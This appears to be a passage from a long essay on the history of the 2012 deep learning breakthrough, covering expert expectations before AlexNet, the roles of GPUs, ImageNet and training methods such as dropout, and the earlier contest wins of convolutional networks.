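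Everyone in the Merck contest used the same ready-made descriptions of the molecules, so Dahl's networks won without replacing hand-designed features. AlexNet did replace them for images, which may be one reason its gain was larger. In speech, Hinton and colleagues found that networks did better with less processed sound, with an error of 20.7% on TIMIT instead of 22.4%. The Merck contest ran only once, so without an earlier trend, nobody can say how many years of progress its result was worth.

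### How the method spread

These results look like one general method spreading from field to field. It took about seven years to get from speech sounds to translation, and researchers often had to adapt it, as Yu did with senones. Sometimes the same people applied it in several fields, as Dahl did when he worked on phone recognition, voice search and drug activity within four years. *Dropout*, the abstract of a December 2012 NIPS talk, credits the same training technique with records in both object recognition and molecular activity.

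A measure of AI progress averaged over all these fields would probably have shown faster progress through the 2010s, with no large jump in any one year, even though people working in image recognition saw a sudden one. Which description matters depends on whether the question is about AI in general or a particular ability.

Because the jumps in speech, images and drug activity shared a method, they are closer to one event that reached several fields at different times, and are not independent evidence that AI tends to advance in leaps. The delay also gave observers some warning. By August 2011, more than a year before AlexNet, anyone following speech research could have read that a deep network had cut errors on a hard, well-known test by a third. This was not enough to predict how much image recognition would improve, since the gains varied so much even between speech tasks.

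## What did experts expect before 2012?

Most computer vision researchers expected hand-designed features to keep giving the best results, and they doubted that neural networks could do much with real photographs. A small group that included Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal expected neural networks to do better eventually, and had said so publicly for years. But nobody seems to have published a forecast of the ImageNet score, so it is hard to say how large the surprise was. Much of the evidence about what people believed comes from recollections written after 2012, which don't always match what the same people wrote at the time.

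### The standing of neural networks in the 2000s

By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's neural networks to read cheques. But the networks then did badly on larger, more complicated pictures, and many researchers moved to support vector machines. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI took an AI course at Princeton in autumn 2008, and both the lecture and the textbook gave him the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. In 2017 Jitendra Malik, a professor of computer vision at Berkeley, recalled a joke from those years that NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would probably reject a paper with "neural network" in its title.

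By 2011 the joke was out of date, at least among machine learning researchers. A blog post from that year, *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011*, describes a growing use of neural networks for language. At ICML 2012, a few months before AlexNet, reviewers accepted papers on neural networks and deep learning at a noticeably higher rate than average.

Computer vision was slower to change. In a 2017 preface to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group at about the time of AlexNet, on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They do not name the paper, but it was probably *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues,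 2012), which describes a network that labels every part of a scene.

The reviewers' objection is more reasonable than it now sounds. If the field's aim was to understand vision, a network that learned everything from examples could score very well and still explain very little, so a better score would not have answered the objection.

### LeCun and the lack of guarantees

Part of the case for support vector machines was mathematical. Training a program means searching for the weights that give the lowest loss, a number that measures how badly the program does on its training examples. A support vector machine's loss is convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a bowl, so a method that keeps going downhill will reach the lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the same method may end in a shallow dip or stall on a flat stretch, and researchers had no theorem to rule this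 out.

Even a tiny network has this problem. LeCun's example had one input, one middle unit and one output, and it had to learn to return 0.5 for 0.5 and −0.5 for −0.5. If each unit simply passes on its weighted input, which is a simplification, the output is w₁w₂x, and the squared errors on the two examples add up to

E = ½(1 − w₁w₂)²

The loss is zero when both weights are 1 and when both are −1. Halfway between, where both weights are 0, the loss is ½, but a convex loss could not be above zero there. The slope at that point is also zero, so a training program that started there would never move.

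LeCun (2007) presented this example in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* at a December 2007 workshop of the NIPS conference, whose members he accused of "convexivitis". He agreed that there was no guarantee, but said this mattered much less than people thought, because large networks gave very consistent results from one training run to the next and many of the dips were equally good. He argued that if a method plainly worked and theory could not explain why, the theory was inadequate.

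LeCun also argued that the methods with guarantees had a drawback. Mathematicians had proved that a program with two layers can approximate any function, but such a program may have to be enormous. His example was deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. For 20 digits, a layered circuit that combines them in pairs needs 19 simple components, while a standard two-layer circuit needs about 524,000. The next year, LeCun's *End-to-End Learning* (2008) listed support vector machines among the useful methods that "won't take us there".

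LeCun also had experimental results. On pictures of objects against plain backgrounds, a support vector machine had an error rate of 11.6% and a convolutional network 5.8%. When the objects were off-centre and the backgrounds cluttered, the support vector machine's error rate was 43.3%, while the network's was 7.8% with images from two cameras and 20.8% with images from one. The two-camera network reduced error by a far larger proportion than AlexNet did, and LeCun had that result almost five years earlier.

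This understandably did not persuade vision researchers. The test came from LeCun's own laboratory and had only a handful of categories, and he claimed success only for recognising objects "with few classes and lots of training samples". Some also suspected that the networks worked only in his hands. He responded with a slide headed "Only Yann can do it" (NOT!) and a link to a version that a programmer named Mike O'Neill had put online.

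### What vision researchers doubted

Malik says he was one of the sceptics. In his account, mainstream vision researchers did not believe that neural networks could compete with their hand-designed features. The networks did well on handwritten digits and tiny pictures, but he says the researchers considered these toy problems. In slides from a 2011 talk, Malik cited LeCun's convolutional networks for reading digits, with error rates as low as 0.4%, which fits this account. So he knew that the networks worked on digits but doubted that this success would carry over to photographs.

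Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a stronger belief. They write in their preface that most vision researchers assumed nobody would ever get a network to recognise objects in natural images just by showing it labelled examples. They wrote this about their opponents in 2017, five years after they won. Malik, one of the researchers they were describing, gave a milder account, also in 2017.

Malik also recalls telling Hinton that to convince vision researchers, he would have to show results on the real-world datasets they used. Hinton took the advice seriously, and Malik likes to think the conversation helped inspire AlexNet, though only his memory supports that claim. If the conversation went as he remembers, at least one prominent sceptic had said beforehand what would change his mind.

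Malik, who was at the workshop in Florence, remembers that the result impressed everyone but that people argued about how broadly it would apply. They asked whether the method would also work for locating objects in a scene and whether other groups could reproduce the result. Some still asked what guaranteed that training would find a good minimum, the objection LeCun had tried to answer in 2007.

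### What the believers expected

The believers were right that deep networks would win, but many of them expected a different kind of training to make it possible. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues wrote in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2006) that training a deep network from random weights often seemed to get stuck in poor solutions. Hinton's group had just proposed a remedy, now known as unsupervised pre-training. This method first trains one layer at a time on unlabelled data, with each layer learning to describe the output of the layer below, and then uses labelled examples to adjust the whole network. In July 2007, LeCun called training networks of this kind "a necessary step" for vision.

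Over the next few years they put much of their effort into learning from unlabelled data. LeCun's group found that pre-training the first layer reduced a network's error on handwritten digits from 0.70% to 0.60%. In June 2012 a team from Google and Stanford, including the Stanford professor Andrew Ng, described a very large network that had learned to detect faces and cats from unlabelled YouTube images. According to Malik, the unsupervised methods had little success on the tests that vision researchers cared about.

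Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet from random weights using only labelled pictures, though they wrote in 2012 that they still expected unsupervised pre-training to help. In their 2017 preface, they say that many researchers had wrongly concluded from experience in the 1980s that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult. The paper by Bengio and colleagues suggests that some leading proponents of deep networks had thought much the same.

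Researchers who believed in deep learning rarely said when they expected it to succeed. LeCun told the 2007 workshop that deep systems would "ultimately" handle vision, speech and language, which has been correct so far, but he set no date by which the prediction could be judged wrong. Hinton has said that after his group's speech results in 2009 he told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's graphics cards. Schmidhuber could cite the contests his team won in 2011. These are signs of confidence, but it would be hard to derive a prediction about ImageNet from any of them.

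The clearest written prediction came just after the contest, when Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in their 2012 paper that all their experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Errors did keep falling quickly, although better network designs also contributed. LeCun also seems to have seen AlexNet as confirmation, since he stood up after the presentation in Florence and said, "This is proof," according to Understanding AI.

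### Karpathy's post of October 2012

On 22 October 2012, ten days after the Florence workshop, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford, published a blog post whose title called AI "really, really far away". The post is about a much harder task than the ImageNet challenge, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that an expert missed a revolution that had already started. People still return to it, as Eversberg (2024) did in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*.

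Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, discussed a photograph of President Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while an aide weighs himself. To see why the photograph is funny, a viewer has to recognise that some of the people are reflections in mirrors and that a foot on the scale will raise the reading. The viewer also has to work out that the aide can't see the foot, that people are sensitive about their weight, and that the onlookers are laughing because they know he is about to be confused. A program that could correctly name the main object in every photograph would still not understand the joke. Karpathy mentioned ImageNet, which tests that skill, only as an example of the narrow tests on which researchers were making progress.

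Karpathy did not mention AlexNet in the post, so we can't tell from it whether the result surprised him. He did not dismiss neural networks either. In *CVPR 2012 Highlights from Andrej Karpathy*, his notes on a vision conference held in June 2012, he said he liked one paper because of its strong connections to deep learning.

Karpathy's post disagreed with people who argued that much more data and a clever learning algorithm would be enough. He thought many crucial pieces were still missing, and he suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. Today's chatbots have no bodies and learned mainly from huge collections of text and pictures, yet they can usually explain what is going on in a photograph, including why it is funny. Karpathy was much too pessimistic about that approach. He was more accurate in saying that a central problem would be getting the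 right training data, since written text seems to have supplied much of what the models know about scales and embarrassment.

His own photograph is no longer a fair test, because his explanation of the joke has been online since 2012 and models have probably seen it in training.

### Yudkowsky and the writers on AI risk

People who worried about advanced AI mostly did not expect it to come from neural networks. One long-time participant in their online discussions remembers that in 2008 neural networks looked astonishingly unimpressive, and that nearly everyone thought they were a very long way off. He names Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, as the exception.

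Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known of these writers, published several posts about neural networks in 2008. In one he complained that after thirty years of being marketed as a revolutionary new idea, they still had not produced real AI. In *Failure By Analogy* he attacked the argument that neural networks were promising because they resemble the brain, and asked why one shouldn't compare them to an earthworm's brain instead. A commenter using the name of Marvin Minsky, who had co-written a famous 1969 book on the limits of early neural networks, objected to Yudkowsky's account of that book. The commenter thought that even a network with many layers could not tell in general whether a picture showed one connected object or several, but admitted he had no proof. Yudkowsky replied that he was "no fan of neurons" himself.

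Readers still disagree about what these posts show. Yudkowsky's defenders say he was arguing that the brain analogy was a bad reason to expect success, which he could do without predicting failure. He had also written that backpropagation worked well on a wide range of problems. In a 2008 essay on global risk, he wrote that neural networks had grown more powerful over decades, but objected that nobody could see how they reached their decisions. His nightmare was that the field would end up with powerful methods of this kind that nobody could make safe.

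His critics reply that someone who expected neural networks to succeed would not have written about them in this tone. They also cite a passage in which his example of a mistaken 1950s idea was that training a neural network on winning and losing chess games would be enough. DeepMind's game-playing programs later learned in a broadly similar way, although most of them also searched through possible moves.

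The critics seem to be right about Yudkowsky's expectations, and the defenders about his argument. One defender conceded during the debate that the posts count against his sense of which research would work, and Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated deep learning. But in 2008 he was writing about general intelligence, and he gave no date or measure of performance. His low hopes for neural networks are therefore very weak evidence of what he would have predicted for a photo-labelling contest.

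### Did anyone forecast the score?

No known numerical forecast of the ImageNet error rate predates the 2012 contest. The organisers did not back a particular method either, and their slides for the Florence workshop listed letting promising techniques emerge through competition as one of the contest's goals. In speech recognition, the closest thing to a forecast is Seide's hope of cutting errors by 16 to 20%, but that figure comes from an article Microsoft published after the result was known.

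A simple forecast that continued the 2010–2011 trend would have put the winning error in 2012 at 23.4% to 23.8%, depending on which of AI Impacts' three scales one uses. The actual figure was 16.4%, about seven points lower. The forecast would also have been too optimistic about hand-designed features, since the best program that used them had an error of 26.2%.

Someone who had followed speech recognition could have made a better forecast. Microsoft's neural networks had cut errors by 16% on voice searches and 32% on telephone calls. The same relative cuts would have lowered the 2011 ImageNet winner's error rate to 21.7% or 17.5%, and the lower figure is close to AlexNet's. But this calculation is much easier in hindsight, because a forecaster at the time would have had to assume that neural networks would help as much with photographs as with speech, which vision researchers doubted.

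Forecasting became easier once there was a trend to follow. In early 2015 a commenter on an online forum noted how quickly the lowest error rate had been falling and guessed that it would reach 3% in that year's contest. The winner's error rate was 3.57%.

Without forecasts from the time, historians have to rely on memory, which can distort the record. People who know how something turned out tend to think they saw it coming, which makes the result look more predictable than it was. But people also enjoy telling stories about a few stubborn outsiders who proved everyone wrong, and these make the earlier scepticism look more complete than it was. Malik's joke about NIPS and the preface's claim about what vision researchers thought would never work both fit that kind of story well.

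The documents that people still read are not a fair sample either. VideoLectures' page for the *NIPS Workshop on Efficient Machine Learning, Whistler 2007* (2007) lists about 47,000 views for LeCun's talk and between 3,000 and 4,100 for each of three others. His fame surely explains some of the difference, but people also have a reason to look up a talk that turned out to be right. Researchers who were just as confident in 2007 about some other unfashionable method, and turned out to be wrong, are much harder to find. This makes it hard to tell how much of the deep learning researchers' success came from good judgement and how much from chance, since one of many confident groups was likely to be right.

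## Why did neural networks start winning then and not earlier?

Neural networks started winning around 2010 mainly because graphics chips let researchers train much larger ones. To recognize photographs, the networks also needed far more labelled examples, which Fei-Fei Li's group began to supply in 2009. New training methods helped, mostly by saving computation or getting more training out of the same pictures, but the basic design was more than twenty years old. How much each factor contributed is less clear, because none would have helped much without the others, and the main studies that try to separate them start from AlexNet and so leave out the years before it.

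### Graphics chips and CUDA

Computing the weighted sums in a neural network layer for a batch of pictures amounts to multiplying one large table of numbers by another. No entry in the resulting table depends on another, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor uses much of its circuitry to store recent data and manage the order of instructions, while a GPU uses more of it for arithmetic. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng used a gaming card with 240 arithmetic units.

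At least one team had trained convolutional networks on a GPU by 2006, but programmers then had to write their calculations as graphics operations. CUDA, which Nvidia released at the end of that year, let them instead write short general-purpose programs that the GPU ran in thousands of parallel copies. Few people wanted it at first. Understanding AI reports that downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

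CUDA did not make the speed automatic. In one of the Stanford team's examples, multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time. The rest went on moving numbers between the computer and the card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the network's weights on the card throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches. They then timed how long a GPU and a two-core processor took to go through a million examples:

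| Weights in the network | Two-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

The GPU helped most with large networks that people had not been able to train before. The comparable published networks the team listed had fewer than 4 million weights. With a GPU, the team could train a network with about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks. Unlike AlexNet, these networks learned from unlabelled images, but the arithmetic is similar.

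AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, each with 512 arithmetic units and 3 gigabytes of memory. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that training it took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, or about a trillion a second over five to six days. If each card did the work of 50 to 100 ordinary processors, as in Cireşan's comparison, a single processor would have needed between one and a half and three years. Researchers also have to train many networks before they find a design that works. In 1993, testing one change to LeCun's digit-reading network could take up to three weeks, according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

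A rich company could train large neural networks without GPUs. Google's 2012 network that learned to detect cats ran on 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). GPUs made large networks affordable for university groups, and most of the people who still believed in neural networks worked at universities.

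### The making of ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li started work at Princeton in January 2007, convinced that computer vision needed more pictures. As a doctoral student she had built Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and had found that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied collections. Most of her colleagues were trying to improve the programs. Li and Krishna (2022) recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that the most popular dataset at the time covered only 20 kinds of object. Li wanted to cover nearly everything a person can recognise, so she took about 22,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words.

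A mentor told Fei-Fei Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea of ImageNet "way too far" and that the trick was to grow with her field, not to leap so far ahead of it. Others doubted, with some reason, that the recognition programs of the day would benefit from so many pictures. The best programs with hand-designed features improved only slightly in the first two ImageNet contests, and Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too much for most algorithms.

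Labelling was the main practical obstacle. Li had planned to hire Princeton students, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They finished in about two years by using Amazon's recently launched Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 50,000 workers in 167 countries took part, and three people looked at each picture. Searching the web for "German shepherd" mostly brought up neat, centred portraits, so the team also tried phrases such as "German shepherd in the kitchen" and searched in other languages.

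A network with 60 million weights needs many pictures because each label carries so little information. Picking one of 1,000 categories takes about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The contest's 1.2 million labels therefore supplied about 12 million bits, or one bit for every five weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this was not enough to prevent considerable overfitting, in which a network fits the quirks of its training pictures. Caltech 101, an older dataset, would have supplied only one bit for every thousand weights. Bits per weight is only a rough guide, because a network can do well even when its examples don't determine every weight, but it gives an idea of how unsuitable the older datasets were for a network of this size.

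The Toronto team also made more training examples from the pictures it had. Random crops and mirror images gave 2,048 versions of each picture. These were nearly copies of one another, but the team said that without them it would have had to use much smaller networks. More real pictures also helped. A similar network with one extra layer, first trained on the full collection of 15 million images, had an error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the standard network.

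The other teams in the 2012 contest had the same 1.2 million pictures, so data alone can't explain why AlexNet beat them. Data explains even less of neural networks' success in speech recognition. Researchers had been testing their systems on recorded telephone calls since the 1990s, and in 2011 Microsoft's network roughly matched a strong older system that had learned from about seven times as many recordings. For speech, greater computing power and better training methods mattered more.

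### Rectified linear units and dropout

AlexNet used rectified linear units, which turn negative sums into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Older networks mostly used functions that level off when the sum is large. Where the curve is flat, changing a weight barely affects the output, so learning slows down. In a small test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, a four-layer network with rectified linear units reached 25% training error six times as fast as one with the older units. Krizhevsky and colleagues said they couldn't have experimented with such large networks using the older units, though they noted that the speedup varies with the network's design.

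Dropout switches units off at random during training, so no unit can depend on any particular other one being active, and each has to learn something useful in many combinations. After training, the network uses all the units and halves their outputs. The team reported that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps and that the network overfitted substantially without it, but they gave no error rate for a network trained without it. This omission is unfortunate because dropout was the newest of AlexNet's main ingredients. Hinton's group first described it in July 2012, after GPU-trained networks had won several contests.

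The team did measure several smaller changes:

| Change | Cut in top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Averaging the guesses for ten crops of each test picture | 1.3 points |
| Twice as many filters in most layers, using the second GPU | 1.2 points |
| Evening out strong responses between neighbouring filters | 1.2 points |
| Letting the areas that the network summarises overlap | 0.3 points |

Even if these effects add up, they total four points. AlexNet beat the best published result from hand-designed features by 8.7 points on the same 2010 photographs. More than half of its lead must therefore have come from factors nobody measured separately, such as the network's overall size, the amount of training data and dropout.

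### Attempts to separate the causes

Karpathy tried to separate methods from data in 2022, by rebuilding the network with which LeCun had read handwritten digits in 1989. It had fewer than 10,000 weights and had taken three days to train on a workstation. On Karpathy's laptop it took 90 seconds. The original digits were lost, so he made a substitute from MNIST, the later digit collection. He then replaced the old training methods with modern ones, including dropout, rectified linear units and small random shifts of the digits. Separately, he gave the network about seven times as many examples. The table gives the number of mistakes on about 2,000 test digits:

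| | 1989 methods | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 training digits | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 training digits | 54 | 24 |

The methods remove 50 mistakes if they are introduced before the extra data and 30 if they are introduced after. The average of the two, known as a Shapley value, is 40 of the 58 mistakes removed in total, which attributes 69% of the improvement to the methods and 31% to the data. Karpathy did not calculate these shares, and they somewhat overstate the methods' contribution because the modern version also trained for nearly four times as long.

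Part of the delay came from what researchers didn't yet know in 1989. Karpathy applied modern methods to LeCun's network from that year and cut its errors by about 60% without making it bigger. He concluded that further large gains would need a bigger network, which in 1989 would have required a bigger computer. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, his comment on the exercise, he gives most of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who had improved chips, hard drives, image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA, and says the Toronto team did the "final assembly".

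In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained AlexNet and a series of later networks on ImageNet, stopped each when it reached AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the arithmetic operations. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the pictures and half as many operations per pass. The necessary computation had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, the long-run trend in chips known as Moore's law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper. The factor of 44 depends somewhat on when training stops, and would have been 30 if the Toronto team had stopped after 62 passes instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy.

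By this measure, better methods could have made up for the lack of GPUs. If training AlexNet on a single processor would have taken one and a half to three years, the methods of 2019 would have cut that to two to four weeks. This is a very rough calculation, and researchers found the best 2019 designs partly through automated searches that themselves used a great deal of computation.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results for more than a hundred image-recognition programs. The model predicts a program's accuracy from its training computation, its number of training images and its year of publication. They attributed any improvement that came with the year alone to better algorithms. They used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one well-known network to another among algorithms, computation and data. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 design trained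 on the same pictures, algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement and computation for 35%. Across all the pairs, algorithms accounted for 25 to 70%, computation for roughly 30 to 50%, and data for 12 to 28% where the training set had grown. They estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months.

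Neither study covers the initial step from hand-designed features to AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown suspect that the first program to achieve something often reduces the computation needed by much more than later refinements do, perhaps a hundredfold or more, but they did not try to measure this for AlexNet. Doing so would require estimating how much computation the older programs would have needed to reach 16% error, and they might never have reached it.

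### Do better methods need large scale?

A method's advantage can depend on how much computation people use. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on language models by comparing the transformer, the design behind most of today's chatbots, with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching to an early form of the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 350. The other changes they tested together cut it by less than a factor of ten. Their networks had at most 29 million weights, so they extrapolated a long way, and a small error in the measured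 trend would change the result considerably.

Researchers have not settled whether most progress works this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main analysis that better algorithms help equally at every scale, and leaves a direct test to future work. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, makes the same simplification and lists it as one of its limitations.

If convolutional networks also gained more from scale than hand-designed features did, small tests in the 2000s would have made the two look closer than they were. Krizhevsky and colleagues believed something like this, writing in 2017 that hand-engineered methods do not scale as well as learning. Karpathy's exercise is a small example of how such tests can mislead. When he shrank an image transformer to the size of the 1989 network, it could not match the convolutional network. Much larger transformers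 are among the best image-recognition programs, so a researcher who compared the two designs in 1989 would have wrongly judged the transformer less promising.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" to describe when an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of the harm done when an idea loses this lottery. Researchers had worked out backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but most of the field didn't take deep networks seriously for about another two decades.

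By Hooker's account, the chip industry had little reason to build specialised chips sooner, because ordinary processors improved so reliably that a specialised chip could be out of date soon after it was finished. Several of the AI computers that companies did build in the 1980s suited programs made of logical rules rather than neural networks, and so did the popular AI languages, Lisp and Prolog. A few groups made chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but without a mass market they could not afford to keep improving them. Video games then created a mass market for chips that happened to be good at the arithmetic neural networks need, which Hooker calls a fluke.

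This is a convincing explanation of why neural networks won late, but it does not show that they won by luck. They won by luck only if a rival method would have done as well on hardware designed for it, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. The standard methods in computer vision could also use GPUs. Researchers had run support vector machines on them by 2008, but this produced nothing like AlexNet's result.

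The capsule network, a later design meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, is a better candidate for an unlucky loser. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Few people will spend years on a design they can't train at a useful size, so nobody knows how good capsule networks could have become. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence the hardware. Chip makers now design their products around neural networks, which makes it harder for an unusual idea to catch up.

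### What people could have foreseen

Several of the ingredients were public well before 2012. Raina and colleagues had published their GPU timings by the summer of 2009, about when the first version of ImageNet came out. In 1998, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had already observed that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get better machines (quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025).

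But the general argument did not include a date. In 1989 the magazine Popular Science was already attributing a revival of neural networks to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning methods. Those are close to the usual explanations for 2012, but anyone who relied on them in 1989 to predict that neural networks would soon dominate would have been more than twenty years early.

The curve for ordinary processors would have misled a forecaster in the other direction. A speed-up of 50 to 100 times equals 11 to 13 years of progress if speed doubles every two years, and by 2009 the clock speed of a single processor had largely stopped rising. A forecaster had to be watching gaming hardware and know that it suited neural networks. No curve would have predicted the dataset, which depended on one professor's decision to ignore advice and on a website that had existed for only a couple of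 years.

Someone who knew about the chips and the pictures still could not have looked up what error rate a network of AlexNet's size would reach. In 1993, researchers at Bell Labs proposed a way to predict a program's performance on a large training set from its results on smaller ones. In principle, someone could have trained convolutional networks on growing portions of ImageNet in 2010 and extrapolated the results, but there is no known forecast of this kind. The forecast would also have required a network large enough to benefit from the extra pictures and a way to keep it from overfitting. Dropout, which the Toronto team used to prevent overfitting, became public less than three months before the contest closed.

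## Would deep learning have taken off without AlexNet?

Deep learning would very probably have taken off without AlexNet, perhaps about a year later. By the autumn of 2012, a Swiss group had been winning image-recognition contests with GPU-trained convolutional networks for more than a year, and LeCun's group was not far behind. Google had also beaten the best earlier result on a much larger version of the ImageNet task. Without ImageNet or cheap GPUs, the delay would probably have been longer.

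### Convolutional networks on GPUs before 2012

The first GPU versions of convolutional networks had little advantage over well-optimized code on an ordinary processor. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) used a graphics card to make character-reading networks 3.1 to 4.1 times faster, but they also made them 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary processor just by rearranging the calculation to suit standard matrix software.

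CUDA made larger but widely varying gains possible. Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig (2010), in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported speed-ups of 2 to 24 times. Uetz and Behnke (2009), at the University of Bonn, reported 8 to 82 times in *Large-scale Object Recognition with CUDA-accelerated Hierarchical Neural Networks*, with the largest networks gaining most. Their network wasn't strictly convolutional, because each unit had its own weights. They trained it on 40,000 pictures cut from photographs of street and indoor scenes, and it misclassified 16.3% of the test pictures when distinguishing 12 kinds of object from one another and from background clutter. They had assembled the dataset themselves and gave no other method's score on it, so a sceptic had nothing to compare the 16.3% with.

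In December 2009, Scherer and Behnke reported in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* speed-ups of 95 to 115 times for networks that did share their weights. They wrote that hardly anyone had explored whether such networks could recognise objects in high-resolution photographs, and that they planned to try it with several GPUs and large datasets. They had already built two computers with eight GPUs each. This plan closely resembles AlexNet, which needed only two GPUs, but their group in Bonn had no comparable result by the time AlexNet won.

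The most successful early work came from Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, where Cireşan worked. In 2010 the group set a new record on MNIST's handwritten digits by training a plain deep network on a GPU, without unsupervised pre-training. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) then described GPU code for convolutional networks of almost any shape. Earlier programmers had fixed the network's design to suit the graphics card, but the group could now try many designs, each in days instead of months. They set records on pictures of toys and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. On MNIST, they cut the error from 1.02% to 0.35% by adding layers, and pointed out that this contradicted the common belief that backpropagation could not train deep networks.

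### The Swiss group's four wins

Schmidhuber (2021), *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, counts four contests that the group's convolutional networks won between May 2011 and September 2012. "DanNet" is his name for Dan Cireşan's network. The contests covered Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, nerve cells in electron microscope images, and dividing cells in breast tissue.

The traffic-sign contest has the best records. In the first stage, in January 2011, the Swiss group got 98.98% of the signs right and LeCun's group 98.97%, according to GTSRB's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* (2011). On a test of about 12,600 pictures, that is a difference of roughly one picture. The gap was wider in the August final, which the organisers describe in Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), *Man vs. Computer*:

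| Entrant | Error | Mistakes on 12,630 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss group, several convolutional networks | 0.54% | 68 |
| Best human volunteer | 0.78% | 99 |
| Average human | 1.16% | 147 |
| LeCun's group, convolutional network | 1.69% | 213 |
| Random forest on hand-designed features | 3.86% | 488 |
| Simple linear method on hand-designed features | 4.32% | 546 |

Stallkamp and colleagues measured human performance in two ways. To estimate average performance, they split the test pictures among 32 people. They then gave eight people a trial of 500 pictures and asked the best of them to label the whole test over several sessions. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) calls the program twice as good as the human test subjects, which is true for the average person. The program made about a third fewer mistakes than the best volunteer. That is still a real lead,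 although labelling small and often blurred pictures isn't much like reading signs from a moving car.

In the breast-tissue contest, programs had to find cells that were dividing, which helps doctors judge how aggressive a cancer is. Seventeen teams submitted results. They were scored by F-measure, which falls when a program misses dividing cells or marks other cells by mistake, and the best score was 0.78 out of 1. In *Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histology Images with Deep Neural Networks*, Cireşan, Giusti and colleagues say they won by a significant margin. But the images contained only 326 dividing cells, which the organisers thought was far too few to show how reliable a program was.

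### Why vision researchers were not convinced

One explanation is that the Swiss group's tests were too small and simple for vision researchers to learn much from them about photographs. Another is that the group won contests those researchers weren't following, and a third is that its winning margins were too small. The table compares three of the group's results with AlexNet's. The Chinese character result comes from the group's own experiments on a standard dataset, not from the contest.

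| Test | Categories | Training pictures | Width in pixels | Best result without convolutional networks | With them | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 39,000 | 48 | 3.86% | 0.54% | 86% |
| Chinese characters | 3,755 | 939,000 | 48 | 10.0% | 6.5% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 50,000 | 32 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 39% |
| ImageNet 2012 | 1,000 | 1.2 million | 224 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 37% |

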